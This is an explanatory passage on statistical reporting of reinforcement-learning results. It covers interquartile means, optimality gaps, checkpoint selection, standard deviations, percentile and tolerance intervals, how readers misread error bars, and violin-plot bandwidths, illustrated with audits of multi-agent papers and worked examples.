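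### Optimality gap and probability of improvement

No single number is enough, in their view, and they recommend two others next to the IQM. The optimality gap is the average amount by which runs fall short of a target γ, usually 1:

```
optimality gap = average of max(0, γ − x) over all runs and tasks
```

A lower optimality gap is better, and in the four-task case it is 0.46. Task D adds nothing to the gap, however high its scores. The failed run on task B adds almost the maximum a run can. If no normalised score can exceed 1, the optimality gap is 1 minus the mean.

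The probability of improvement compares two methods, X and Y. On each task, the researcher compares every run of X with every run of Y, counting 1 when X scores higher, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise:

```
P(X > Y) on one task = (total count) / (runs of X × runs of Y)
```

The reported probability of improvement is averaged over tasks and ignores how much better or worse a run is. Suppose method Y scores 85 in all ten runs on the game from the ten-run example. The original method, X, scores higher in 70 of the 100 comparisons, so its probability of improvement is 0.7, even though its mean is 17.6 points lower than Y's.

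Agarwal and colleagues found that on Procgen, a suite of 16 games, a number of published methods claimed as improvements had only a 50–70% chance of beating the older method on a random game. For one pair of algorithms, the chance was 40–50%. The researchers found that the ranking of algorithms could change with the choice of summary, so they also recommend performance profiles, which are curves showing the share of runs above each score.

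### What multi-agent papers were reporting

Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues brought these tools to multi-agent learning in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*. They argue that when all agents share one reward, there is only one return to track, so methods built for single agents apply directly. Their work does not cover games in which agents compete or have partly different goals.

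They began with an audit of 75 papers on cooperative learning, published between 2016 and early 2022 at conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAMAS. This is what the papers gave as a measure of uncertainty:

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| None | 33.8% |
| Standard deviation | 31.2% |
| 95% confidence interval | 20.8% |
| Interquartile range | 13.0% |
| 99.5% confidence interval | 1.3% |

A third of the papers reported no measure of spread or uncertainty. Others reported the standard deviation or the interquartile range (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles), but these measure spread, so on a strict reading only about 22% of papers reported the precision of their averages.

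Gorsane and colleagues found that 22 of the 75 papers did not give the number of independent training runs, and 21 did not explain how they combined the results from those runs. Only one used a statistical test. Eight combined results over several maps or environments, so the pooled summary that Agarwal and colleagues recommended had few precedents in the field.

One consequence is that published win rates for QMIX, the most widely used algorithm in the audit, differ widely between papers on the same StarCraft map. Differences in game version and training length explain some of this, but papers that matched on both still disagreed.

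Much the same group followed up with *How much can change in a year* (Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2023), which added 29 papers from April to December 2022. It compares a share of 33.8% in the older papers with 31% in the newer ones. The first figure matches the share that gave no measure of uncertainty, so that share seems to have barely changed, though with only 29 newer papers a difference of a few percentage points would mean little. A fifth of the newer papers still did not say how they had aggregated their runs.

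### Ten runs, 32 episodes, 320 episodes

Gorsane and colleagues then propose a default procedure for a cooperative benchmark:

1. Train each algorithm ten times on each task, for two million timesteps (rounds of actions) per run.
2. Every 10,000 timesteps, pause training and play 32 evaluation episodes. For each task, plot the mean return at each pause with a 95% confidence interval.
3. Take the best joint policy found during training and play 320 new episodes with it. The mean return over these episodes is the run's score.
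4. Normalise the scores on each task, using the lowest and highest return that any of the compared algorithms achieved.
5. Arrange each algorithm's scores in a table of runs by tasks, and report the IQM and optimality gap with stratified bootstrap intervals, plus probabilities of improvement and performance profiles.

They also ask researchers to publish the raw scores, which lets a reader calculate any other summary.

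The procedure uses the mean for a single task and the IQM only for the pool. Because step 4 confines all scores to the range from 0 to 1, the optimality gap in step 5 equals 1 minus the mean. A researcher who follows the whole procedure therefore also reports the ordinary mean indirectly, and a reader can compare it with the IQM to see whether trimming made a difference.

A drawback of step 4 is that an algorithm's normalised score depends on which others are in the comparison. If three algorithms have returns of 10, 18 and 20 on a task, the middle one gets 0.8. Without the weakest, it would get 0, even though its agents have not changed. Fixed reference points, such as the scores of a random player and a human, avoid this, though many multi-agent tasks have no agreed human score.

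Agarwal and colleagues released a Python package for this, rliable. *MARL-eval*, the official implementation of Gorsane and colleagues' procedure, builds on it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still recommended rliable in August 2026. *BenchMARL* (2023) is a library that standardises training, and its stated aim is to address a "reproducibility crisis" in the field.

Recent multi-agent papers differ in how they report results. *SACHI* (2026), which proposes a new method for coordinating agents, pools normalised scores over its environments and reports the mean, median, IQM and optimality gap with 95% bootstrap intervals. It takes the two reference points for normalisation from the competing methods alone, so the new method can score above 1. *MAGIC* (2026), published the same month, follows the older practice of running five seeds and reporting standard deviations or shaded bands.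 Two papers are too few to tell which practice is more common.

### What the best checkpoint does to a score

Step 3 scores a run by its best checkpoint, a copy of the agents saved partway through training, whereas many researchers use the agents at the end of training. Picking the best checkpoint raises the score in two ways.

One is luck. Suppose a team's policy stops changing early on and wins half its battles from then on. A check of 32 episodes measures its win rate with a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Two million timesteps allow 200 such checks, and the highest of the 200 measured win rates will be about 74% on average, even though the policy hasn't improved. The 320 new episodes are meant to remove this error, since the chosen policy has to play again and will win about half of them.

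Evaluating the best checkpoint on new episodes still doesn't account for the possibility that the policy may have got worse after its peak. A team that reaches a 90% win rate and later falls to 20% still scores about 90%. Gorsane and colleagues defend this by arguing that practitioners usually keep the best checkpoint as their final model. That is reasonable for someone who will deploy the saved agents, but the score doesn't show whether training is stable, and it isn't comparable with a score from the end of training.

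Agarwal and colleagues show how far picking the best result can distort a comparison. The published result for CURL, a single-agent algorithm, was the highest of ten evaluations during training, and it put CURL ahead of an older algorithm, DER. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by the same rule, it came out far above CURL. The published results for another algorithm, SUNRISE, used the best of eight settings for each game. Agarwal and colleagues gave DER a dummy setting that had no effect, picked the best of eight results for each game, and reproduced much of SUNRISE's apparent gain.

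Some selection of checkpoints by score remains common in single-agent work. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports scores from whichever of 50 checkpoints had the highest IQM over all tasks. Choosing one checkpoint for all tasks leaves less room for luck than choosing one for each run, but the highest score is still partly luck unless the selected agents are evaluated again in new episodes.

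### Six maps instead of fourteen

A stratified interval is calculated for a fixed list of tasks, which the researcher is free to choose. Gorsane and colleagues tested the effects of this choice using results from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), in which a team of agents fights enemy units on a variety of maps.

SMAC's creators had published their raw data from five runs of four algorithms on 14 maps. Two of the algorithms, VDN and QMIX, are closely related. VDN estimates how good a joint action is by adding up a value for each agent, while QMIX uses a learned network to combine the same kind of values. Analyzing the data from all 14 maps with the tools of Agarwal and colleagues confirmed the original conclusion that QMIX was the best of the four, both in final win rate and in learning speed.

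Gorsane and colleagues then computed the same statistics from the same runs but kept only six maps (two easy, two medium and two hard), a number and mix typical of published papers. QMIX's lead over VDN disappeared, and VDN now appeared to learn faster.

One subset is enough to show that such a reversal can happen, but not how often it would happen across the 3,003 ways to pick six maps from 14. Still, an author who looks at the results before choosing the maps needs to find only one such subset. Gorsane and colleagues want the designers of each environment to fix a compulsory set of tasks, which seems a better remedy than any interval. Resampling the maps along with the runs would at least show readers that the conclusion depends on the maps, though it could not correct for a deliberate choice.

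### Can trimming delete the failures that matter?

*SACHI* describes the IQM as "robust to both lucky outliers and catastrophic seeds", but researchers disagree about whether robustness to catastrophic seeds is a virtue. Patterson and colleagues argue that these seeds reflect how the algorithm behaves. In nearly every environment they tested, they saw rare but severe failures of individual deep Q-learning agents. In Lunar Lander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft, some agents flew off and collected enormous penalties until the episode was cut short. In Cliff World, a few learned to jump off the cliff immediately every time. Patterson and colleagues write that dropping such runs amounts to ignoring the algorithm's shortcomings. They note that laboratories do exclude some poorly performing rats, but only because biologists have identified genes that cause the poor performance, and nobody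 has comparable grounds for excluding an agent.

The ten-run example shows what trimming does on a single task. A quarter of ten runs is 2.5. Dropping two runs from each end leaves 12, 88, 90, 91, 92 and 93, with an IQM of 77.7. Dropping exactly 2.5 from each end, which gives the runs that scored 12 and 93 half weight, makes it 82.7. Either value lies between the mean of 67.4 and the median of 90.5. (In a pool of several hundred scores, the rounding hardly matters.)

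Here three runs in ten failed, so at least part of one failure survives the cut. Now replace the failures one at a time with runs that score 92, and drop two runs from each end as before:

| Failed runs out of ten | Mean | IQM |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.4 | 77.7 |
| 2 | 75.4 | 91.0 |
| 1 | 83.6 | 91.7 |
| 0 | 92.0 | 92.0 |

Measured by IQM, a method that fails in a fifth of its runs scores one point lower than a method that never fails. The IQM also doesn't depend on how badly the two runs failed. If the game had no minimum score and they scored −500 each, the mean would fall to −26.4 and the IQM would still be 91.0.

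Trimming can reverse a comparison. A method that scores 85 every time beats the method with two failures by almost ten points on the mean but loses to it by six on the IQM. In multi-agent learning, the trimmed runs may be the ones that settled into a different joint behaviour. If one pair in five learns to hunt hare in the Stag Hunt, the IQM is 4, the payoff for hunting stag, and the report omits the other equilibrium.

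The IQM is also less precise than the mean for the original ten runs. Its percentile bootstrap interval extends from about 37 to 93, compared with 42.6 to 91.1 for the mean. Because the scores fall into two separate groups, one more failure in a resample lowers the mean by about 8 points but can lower the IQM by nearly 14.

Gorsane and colleagues' demonstration shows the same pattern. They trained three algorithms ten times each on a single task from Flatland, a simulation in which agents steer trains across a rail network. For QMIX, the mean normalised return was 0.556 (interval 0.284 to 0.828) and the IQM was 0.593 (interval 0.189 to 0.949). The IQM also had the wider interval for the other two algorithms. Trimming can also remove rare successes. With the simplest algorithm, in which each agent learns independently, the mean share of trains that reached their destination was 4.8%, but the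 IQM was 1.5%. Gorsane and colleagues note that using more tasks would better demonstrate the tools' strength.

Patterson and colleagues report, from correspondence with Agarwal and colleagues, that the interquartile mean (IQM) was meant for collections of environments. Some Atari games are almost trivial for current methods and others almost impossible, and neither kind helps to tell two algorithms apart. Patterson and colleagues agree that trimming makes a lot of sense there. They object to researchers who choose the IQM because it seems to need fewer runs, without asking whether it measures what they care about. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does use the IQM on single tasks, drawing learning curves from the IQM over seeds.

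The reply holds up better than it may seem, because a failed run still affects a pooled IQM after it has been trimmed. It fills a place in the bottom quarter, which moves some other low score into the middle half. In the four-task case, if the failed run on task B had scored 0.45 instead of 0.01, the IQM would have been 0.63 instead of 0.57. More generally, suppose pooled scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a fifth of runs on every task then drop to 0. The mean falls from 0.50 to 0.40, and the IQM falls further, to about 0.38. A pooled IQM can therefore be quite sensitive to how often runs fail, though not to how badly they fail.

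The protection disappears when a method does about equally well on most tasks. If successful runs reach a win rate of about 98% on every map and a fifth of runs win nothing, the pooled IQM is about 98% and the mean about 78%. This is a realistic worry for SMAC, where, according to Gorsane and colleagues, the best published win rates on most of the 14 popular maps were at or near 100% by 2021. On a nearly solved benchmark, pooling many maps gives much the same result as running one map many times, so Patterson and colleagues' objection applies in full.

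Agarwal and colleagues also suggest reporting the mean of the lowest quarter of runs. They intended this measure for tracking progress on hard games, but it also covers the low scores that the IQM leaves out. In the ten-run example it is about 10. A reader who sees that next to the IQM of 77.7 will know that some runs failed, and will want to see the individual scores.

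## Reporting how widely runs differ: standard deviations and percentiles

A company that trains one team of warehouse robots gets a single run, which may fail even if the average over many runs is good. Researchers who prioritize reporting the spread between runs write for this kind of user. They argue that the company can't use a confidence interval to judge what to expect from its run, because the interval narrows as runs are added, while the differences between runs remain.

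Tanaka and Mahmood call it a misuse to present error bars for the standard error, or for the bootstrap interval around an interquartile mean, as a measure of variation. They studied single agents, training two standard algorithms, PPO and SAC, a hundred times each on 59 simulated robot-control tasks. They scored each run by its average return over all of training, so an agent that learns late scores lower than one that learns early, even if they finish level. In the results they plot, both kinds of error bar cover only a small part of the range of the hundred runs' scores.

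### When one standard deviation describes the runs

Researchers usually show the spread as a bar of one standard deviation on each side of the mean. If scores are normally distributed, about 68% of runs fall inside the bar and about 95% fall within two standard deviations of the mean. For example, if such scores average 70 on a game scored from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 6, about two thirds of new runs should land between 64 and 76, and only about one in forty below 58.

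This works when the scores have one peak, lie roughly evenly around it, and stay well away from the limits of the scale. Even then, ten runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. For that estimate of 6, a 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation extends from 4.1 to 11.0.

The ten-run example meets none of these conditions. Its bar runs from 27.7 to 107.1, seven points above the maximum score of 100, and the three failed runs (8, 10 and 12) lie below it. No run scored between 27.7 and 88, a range that covers most of the bar. A reader who pictured a bell curve with this mean and standard deviation would expect a fifth of runs to score above 100.

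Some algebra shows that the example is not a freak. Suppose a share p of runs fail with the same score, and the rest succeed with a score d points higher:

```
distance from the mean down to the failures = (1 − p) × d
standard deviation                          = d × √( p(1 − p) )
```

The failures lie outside the bar when their distance from the mean is greater than the standard deviation, which simplifies to p < 1/2. A bar of one standard deviation therefore leaves out the failures whenever they are a minority, however bad they are. A bar of two standard deviations includes them only if at least one run in five fails.

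Tanaka and Mahmood ran PPO a hundred times on pendulum-swingup, where an agent has to swing a pole upright and keep it there. About 30% of the runs failed, with scores near 0, and the standard-deviation bar did not reach those scores. On tasks whose scores had a single peak and a long tail, the bar sat close to the peak and left much of the tail uncovered.

They call this underreporting, which is a slightly unfair criticism of the standard deviation. A bar that leaves out 30% of runs is close to the 32% expected when scores are normally distributed. The problem is that the bar doesn't show where the missing runs are. With normal scores, 16% lie beyond each end, most of them not far beyond. In the pendulum task, the missing runs were the failures, all below the bar, and nothing about the bar would lead a reader to expect them there.

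Such cases are common, since about two thirds of the results in their survey departed significantly from a normal distribution. If the mean plus or minus two standard deviations passes either limit of the scale, the scores are unlikely to be close to normal.

### Scores that pile up at a limit

Many tasks have a highest or lowest possible return, and good or bad runs cluster there. In *RLDiscover*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite the code of single-agent learning algorithms, then trained agents with the rewritten versions. One of their tasks was CartPole, where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart and can score at most 500 points. They summarise three runs of the rewritten algorithm, which scored 500, 500 and 353.6, as 451.2 ± 69.0.

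As a symmetric error bar, the ±69.0 runs from 382.2 to 520.2. The upper end is higher than any agent can score, and the lower end is still above the score of the one weak run. Li and colleagues point this out, describing the ±69.0 as one-sided censoring because the ceiling hides any difference between the two best agents, so all the recorded variation comes from the third agent's lower score.

The figure also depends on the divisor. They divided the sum of squared deviations by three, the number of runs. The usual formula for a sample divides by one less than the number of runs, here two, which gives 84.5. That makes the standard deviation 22% larger with three runs, but only 5% larger with ten.

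On a robot-arm task called pick-place, the same three seeds gave returns of 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9, for a mean and standard deviation of 964.7 ± 1,359.5. The lower end of that error bar is about −395, although every return was positive. The three raw scores are far clearer than the summary and take up less space.

Researchers can also bound the results unintentionally by limiting the number of steps in an episode, which caps the penalty a stuck agent can collect. Patterson and colleagues trained single agents on Mountain Car with limits of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps. The shorter limits clipped the worst results, so the runs looked better and more alike. A small standard deviation in such an experiment may be due more to the episode limit than to the algorithm.

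### From the 5th percentile to the 95th

Percentiles need no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Tanaka and Mahmood propose reporting the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the scores as a share of the scale:

```
min-max IPR-90 = (95th percentile − 5th percentile) / (M − m) × 100%
```

M and m are the highest and lowest returns on the task, and IPR stands for inter-percentile range. They chose the central 90% as a compromise, because a narrower range would hide risks and the full range from worst to best would depend on two runs out of a hundred. They concede that the 90% figure has no theoretical basis.

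For the ten runs, the 5th percentile is 8.9 and the 95th is 95.1, so the measure is 86.2%. With so few runs, software has to interpolate between neighbouring scores, and other interpolation conventions give values as high as 88%. The table shows the results when the failures are replaced one at a time by runs that score 92.

| Failed runs out of ten | Mean ± one standard deviation | 5th to 95th percentile |
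|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27.7 to 107.1 | 8.9 to 95.1 |
| 2 | 40.3 to 110.5 | 8.9 to 95.1 |
| 1 | 56.9 to 110.3 | 44.0 to 95.1 |
| 0 | 89.8 to 94.2 | 88.9 to 95.1 |

The percentile range always stays within the scoring scale. With either two or three failures, its lower end reaches the failed runs' scores, and the range is the same in both cases. It therefore shows how bad a poor run can be but gives little indication of how often one happens. The 44.0 in the third row is interpolated between 8 and 88, and no run scored near it.

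With very many runs, the lower end would jump from the successes to the failures as the failure rate rose past 5%, for example from 4% to 6%. Deep Q-learning on PuddleWorld is right at that threshold, since about one run in twenty did very badly.

Dividing by the range of the scale lets a researcher compare tasks. On the DeepMind Control Suite, which supplied 48 of the 59 tasks, returns fall between 0 and 1,000 by design. The other tasks have no such limits, so Tanaka and Mahmood used the lowest and highest returns in any of their experiments. As a result, a new lowest return from any algorithm would make every range on that task look smaller.

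An algorithm that always fails can also have a narrow range, so when they compared four algorithms on the 48 tasks, they left out 27 on which at least one algorithm's 95th-percentile run scored below 200. On the other 21, the average range was 29.3% for PPO, 19.9% for SAC, 12.0% for TD-MPC, which plans ahead with a learned model of the environment, and 18.2% for its successor TD-MPC2. All four averages were above the 5% they treat as a reasonable target, which was the widest range they had seen when training image classifiers and similar systems on fixed data.

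Percentiles are most useful for comparing algorithms, because they can show whether one algorithm's near-worst runs beat another's near-best ones. Two means with confidence intervals cannot show this. Tanaka and Mahmood compared deep Q-learning with Rainbow, an improved version of it, on five Atari games, again with a hundred runs each. The ranges were similar, 17.4% and 14.3% on average. But Rainbow's 5th percentile averaged 48.8% of the scale, while deep Q-learning's 95th percentile averaged only 28.4%, so Rainbow's near-worst runs generally beat deep Q-learning's near-best ones.

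### Highlighting whole learning curves

Plots of training progress have the same problem at every step. The usual plot averages the runs at each point in time and shades a band around the average. Suppose three teams each jump from 10 points to 92, one after a million steps of training, one after two million and one after three. The mean rises to about 37, then 65, then 92, as if the teams learned gradually, though no team ever scored 37 or 65. In the pendulum task, both the mean curve and its shaded band followed a trend that no individual run followed.

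Tanaka and Mahmood instead rank the runs by score and highlight the learning curves of the runs at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, with the others faint in the background. Each highlighted curve shows a single actual run, so a reader can see whether a poor run never learned, learned late, or learned and then collapsed. These problems may need different remedies.

Patterson and colleagues do something similar with 50 deep Q-learning agents on Mountain Car, plotting the curve of the agent with the median average return. This curve moves up and down considerably more than the mean curve, because averaging over agents smooths out the individual swings that a team running a single trained agent would see.

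An older alternative, the functional boxplot, ranks curves by how much of the time each one lies between pairs of the others, then shades the area spanned by the most central half of the curves. In Tanaka and Mahmood's examples, the shaded area covers much of the variation, but its edges are still computed step by step and need not follow any single run. They prefer highlighting because it is simpler to compute and readers need only know what a percentile is.

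### Tolerance intervals and the runs nobody has made

The 5th percentile of a sample describes only runs that already exist. Patterson and colleagues recommend a tolerance interval when the question is about the next run, as it is for the company with the robots. The interval is built to contain a share β of all possible runs with confidence 1 − α. They use β = 0.9 and α = 0.05, so the interval should contain 90% of possible runs in 95% of experiments.

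The calculation starts from the sample's percentiles and moves them outwards. Each run has a 10% chance of falling outside the middle 90% of the true distribution, so the number of such runs in a sample follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in repeated tosses of a biased coin. The researcher uses that distribution to find how many of the highest and lowest scores to cut off, which is fewer when there are fewer runs.

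Without an assumption about the shape of the distribution, the interval can't extend past the lowest and highest scores. The confidence that this full range contains a share β of possible runs is:

```
confidence = 1 − βⁿ − n(1 − β)βⁿ⁻¹
```

For β = 0.9, the two subtracted terms are the chances that no runs and exactly one run out of n fall in a given tenth of the distribution. With ten runs, these are 0.349 and 0.387, which leaves a 0.264 chance that at least two runs fall there.

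| Runs | Confidence that lowest to highest contains 90% of possible runs | Chance of seeing any run from the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8% | 23% |
| 10 | 26% | 40% |
| 20 | 61% | 64% |
| 50 | 97% | 92% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 99% |

A researcher needs 46 runs to be 95% confident that the range from the lowest result to the highest contains at least 90% of possible runs, so the 50 that Patterson and colleagues made on Mountain Car were only just enough. With ten runs, the widest interval available is 8 to 96, and the confidence that it contains 90% of possible runs is only 26%. The researcher can be 95% confident that it contains at least 60% of them.

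The last column shows why ten runs give so little information about the 5th percentile. In 60% of ten-run experiments, no run comes from the worst 5%, so every observed score, and any estimate interpolated between those scores, lies above the true 5th percentile.

An approximation for large samples, which Tanaka and Mahmood give in an appendix, makes the same point from another side:

```
variance of the sample percentile ≈ q(1 − q) / ( n × f² )
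```

Here q is the percentile as a fraction, such as 0.05, and f is the density of runs at that percentile. Runs are sparse in the tails, so f is small there and the variance is large. For normally distributed scores, the standard error of the 5th percentile is about 2.1 times that of the mean.

Assuming that scores are normally distributed makes it possible to compute a tolerance interval from few runs. With ten runs, a 90% tolerance interval is then the mean plus or minus 2.84 standard deviations. This gives 53 to 87 for the well-behaved game with a mean of 70, and −45 to 180 for the original ten-run example. These intervals depend mostly on the normality assumption, which fails in the cases where the spread matters most.

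Tanaka and Mahmood considered tolerance intervals and decided against them. They argue that the adjustment adds complexity that may be unnecessary for measuring variation and can make results harder to interpret. Their objection is reasonable at a hundred runs. The tolerance interval then cuts off two or three scores at each end, while the plain percentile range cuts off about five, and few readers would draw different conclusions from the two.

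They acknowledge that their measure is less accurate with fewer runs, but maintain that even with five it reflects the observed spread better than a standard deviation does. They are probably right about the observed spread, but one of their reasons for measuring variation is to judge the risk of using an algorithm, and that risk depends on future runs. Allowing for sampling error matters most when there are few runs, so simplicity is a weak reason to omit it in that case. With ten runs, it is better to report the lowest and highest scores, labelled as such, than the 5th percentile.

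### What readers take from an error bar

This would matter less if readers worked out the spread themselves. They can in principle get the standard deviation by multiplying the standard error by the square root of the number of runs. Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020), in *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*, tested whether people make any such adjustment.

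Researchers recruited 2,400 people online for an imaginary contest in which the player who slides a boulder furthest across the ice wins 250 "Ice Dollars". Participants could rent a special boulder. The standard boulder slid 100 metres on average and the special one 104, both with a standard deviation of 15.3 metres, so renting raised the chance of winning from 50% to only 57%.

Everyone saw results from the same 1,000 slides per boulder. Some saw bars showing the 95% confidence interval of each mean, less than a metre on either side. Others saw bars 30 metres long on either side, which covered 95% of individual slides. After removing people who had taken part in a pilot or failed an attention check, Hofman and colleagues had 1,743 answers. With captions that matched the bars, the averages were:

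| | Saw confidence intervals | Saw the spread of slides | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of winning | 86% | 67% | 57% |
| Price they would pay | 80 | 50 | 17.5 |

The correct price assumes someone who cares only about expected winnings. Both groups were too optimistic, but those who saw confidence intervals were much more so. Describing both kinds of interval in the caption narrowed the gap in price to 72 versus 54.

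In a second experiment, 1,830 people who passed the same check placed 100 balls along a scale of distances to show how they thought the slide distances were distributed. People in every group judged the averages well. For the small advantage used before, the true standard deviation was 15.3 metres. The distributions people built had a standard deviation of about 11 metres if they had seen confidence intervals, and about 17.5 if they had seen the spread of slides or an animation of individual slides. Redrawing the confidence intervals on an axis long enough for the full spread lowered the price people would pay from 88 to 70, still well above the 52 offered by those who saw the spread.

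These participants were members of the public. *An illusion of predictability in scientific results* (Zhang, Heck and colleagues, 2023) reports three further experiments with medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty. Experts who saw only the uncertainty of the mean also overestimated the effects, while those who were also shown the variation in outcomes judged them more accurately. In a 2005 study by Belia and others, which Hofman and colleagues cite, most of the psychologists, neuroscientists and medical researchers did not understand how overlapping error bars relate to statistical significance.

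Marking the mean may be a small part of the problem. Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020), in *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*, tested eight ways of drawing uncertainty and found that adding a marker for the mean slightly biased people's judgements.

The numbers from the boulder game do not carry over directly to reinforcement learning, where samples are much smaller. With 1,000 slides, the confidence interval was about 32 times narrower than the spread. A 95% t-interval extends 1.24 standard deviations on each side of the mean with five training runs, 0.72 with ten, and 0.28 with fifty. Someone who mistakes the interval for a standard-deviation bar will therefore overestimate how much runs differ in an experiment with five runs, and underestimate it by a factor of more than three in an experiment with fifty.

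### What the caption has to say

Readers can't infer the meaning of an error bar from a field's usual practice. A review of *Nature Methods* articles from 2012, which Hofman and colleagues also cite, found that 49% of error bars showed standard errors and 42% showed standard deviations. Another 5% were unexplained, and only one bar showed a 95% confidence interval.

The caption has to state whether it reports a standard deviation, standard error, confidence interval, percentile range or tolerance interval. For any interval, it also has to give the level and the method used to compute it. For a tolerance interval, that means giving both the proportion of runs it is meant to cover and the confidence level. With three or four runs, it is also worth stating whether the standard deviation divides by n or n − 1.

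The caption should also give the number of training runs and state that the bar measures variation between runs, not between episodes of one run. It should explain how each run is scored, since an average over all of training and a test at the end can give quite different spreads, and mention any limit on the scale.

Plots of multi-agent results also need to state whose return they show. Suppose a game has two equilibria, one that pays 6 to the first agent and 2 to the second, and another that pays 2 to the first and 6 to the second. The team's total return is 8 in every run, with a standard deviation of zero, but the first agent's return is 6 in some runs and 2 in others. An error bar of zero length for the team would be accurate but would hide the variation that matters to the first agent's owner.

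For the ten-run example, this caption might be enough: "Team return on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged over 100 evaluation episodes after training, for ten runs with different seeds. The dot shows the mean, the thick bar shows the 95% t-interval for the mean, and the thin bar runs from the lowest run to the highest."

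## Showing every run: violin plots and other distribution plots

A bar from the lowest run to the highest shows that the ten teams in the example scored between 8 and 96, but it would look the same if the other eight scores were spread evenly between those two. Means, trimmed averages and standard deviations can also be the same for very different sets of runs. Some researchers therefore want results shown as a distribution, either with every run visible or with a curve showing where runs are common or rare.

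Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) argued in *Let's Play Again* for showing the full distribution of scores in reinforcement learning. They trained single agents on five Atari games with three standard algorithms, using ten seeds for each combination, and had every trained agent play 100 games. On Q*bert, the agents trained with one algorithm averaged 2,425 points with a standard error of only 54, but scores near that mean were among the rarest. On Breakout, scores with a mean of 209.3 and a standard error of 3.2 covered nearly the whole range possible in the first level.

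Clary and colleagues also gave each seed its own colour, which let them distinguish two situations that a single pooled distribution would confuse. On Q*bert, the same trained agent's games fell into two groups, good and bad. On Space Invaders, the two peaks appeared only when they pooled the games of all ten agents. Someone choosing an agent to deploy could therefore avoid the low scores by picking a better one on Space Invaders, but not on Q*bert.

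Playing more games with a trained agent takes far less compute than training another, which is a good reason to test each agent thoroughly. But extra games don't show how the next training run will turn out, so a plot of run-to-run variation should have one point per run.

### Building a violin plot

Hintze and Nelson (1998), in *Violin Plots*, combined two older displays, the box plot and the smoothed histogram. One of the first data sets they tried gave a shape like a violin, hence the name. Most current software draws the plot in four steps:

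1. Place a small bump, usually bell-shaped, at each score.
2. Add the bumps together. The resulting curve is the kernel density estimate.
3. Turn the curve on its side and mirror it, so that the width of the shape at any score is proportional to the estimated density there.
4. Draw a box plot or the individual scores inside. Some plots omit this step.

For n scores x₁ to xₙ, the curve is:

```
f(x) = ( K((x − x₁)/h) + … + K((x − xₙ)/h) ) / (n × h),     K(u) = e^(−u²/2) / √(2π)
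```

The two halves of the violin are identical, and mirroring only makes the shape easier to see. The important choice is the bandwidth h, which sets how far each bump spreads. Many programs choose it by Scott's rule, which in its simplest form multiplies the standard deviation s by a factor that shrinks slowly as runs are added:

```
h = s × n^(−1/5)
```

For the ten runs, s is 39.7 and the factor is 0.631, so h is 25.0. Some software also extends the violin two bandwidths past the lowest and highest scores, as the Python library seaborn does by default. The violin then reaches from about −42 (8 − 50) to 146 (96 + 50), in a game scored from 0 to 100. In the sketch below, each dot is a run within the 20-point band around the score on the left.

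```
  140              ####
  120         ##############
  100   ##########################     ●●●●●●
   80   ##########################     ●
   60         ##############
   40           ##########
   20          ############            ●●
    0          ############            ●
  −20             ######
  −40               ##
```

The violin has two bulges, near 10 and near 92, so a careful reader would see that the runs fell into two groups. But much of the rest of the shape is misleading. More than a third of the violin's area lies at scores that cannot occur, and at a score of 40 it is still three quarters as wide as it is at the failed runs' scores, although no team scored between 12 and 88.

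### What Scott's rule does with five runs

Suppose the group had made only five runs. The table shows five runs with one failure, five runs with two failures, the original ten runs, and a hundred runs made by repeating each of the ten scores ten times. The last column gives the violin's narrowest width between the failures and the other runs as a share of its width at the failures.

| Scores | Bandwidth | Violin extends | Narrowest width between groups |
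|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 88, 91, 93, 96 | 26.7 | −43 to 149 | 98% |
| 10, 12, 90, 92, 94 | 32.2 | −54 to 158 | 99% |
| The original ten | 25.0 | −42 to 146 | 75% |
| A hundred in the same pattern | 15.1 | −22 to 126 | 8% |

With five runs, the narrowing is too slight to notice, and the violin looks like one broad group with a tail. A common variant of Scott's rule multiplies the bandwidth by 1.06, which removes the second bulge in both five-run cases.

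It might seem that groups this far apart should be hard to miss. But the standard deviation in Scott's rule comes almost entirely from the gap between the groups, so a wider gap leads to more smoothing. For two tight groups d points apart, with a share p of the runs in the lower one:

```
d / h = n^(1/5) × √( (n − 1) / (n × p × (1 − p)) )
```

The gap does not appear on the right-hand side. If the successful teams had scored 1,000 instead of 92, the violin would have almost the same shape on a longer axis. Only more runs, or a different share of failures, would separate the bulges more clearly. Scott's rule suits data with one roughly normal peak and smooths too much when there are two.

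### Other bandwidths

A researcher can also set the bandwidth by hand. Raising it from 25 to 31 merges the two bulges of the ten-run violin into one. Lowering it to 4 shows these data best, with two clean bulges and nothing between them. At 0.7, the violin breaks into six peaks, at 8, 10, 12, 88, 92 and 96, most of which reflect only the accidental spacing of a few scores.

Hintze and Nelson used a flat bump instead of a bell-shaped one, so their density at a score is the share of the data inside a window centred on that score, divided by the window's width. They recommend a window of 10 to 40% of the data's range, and say that about 15% often works well. The ten scores have a range of 88 points, so the widest recommended window is 35 points, which would leave the violin empty from about 30 to 70.

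The bandwidths of a bell-shaped bump and a flat window can be compared by converting each to a standard deviation. A bell-shaped bump with h = 25 spreads each score about as much as a flat window 87 points wide, or 99% of the range. By Hintze and Nelson's guideline, Scott's rule therefore smooths these runs more than twice as much as it should.

Their rule of thumb from practice, at least 30 observations, is a greater obstacle because few multi-agent experiments have 30 runs per method. With fewer observations, a narrow bandwidth produces bumps that come from single data points, while a wide one gives what they call "the illusion of knowing the shape of the distribution". In the ten-run example, we can tell that a bandwidth of 4 works well because the two groups are visible in the list of scores, but that also means the violin is hardly needed.

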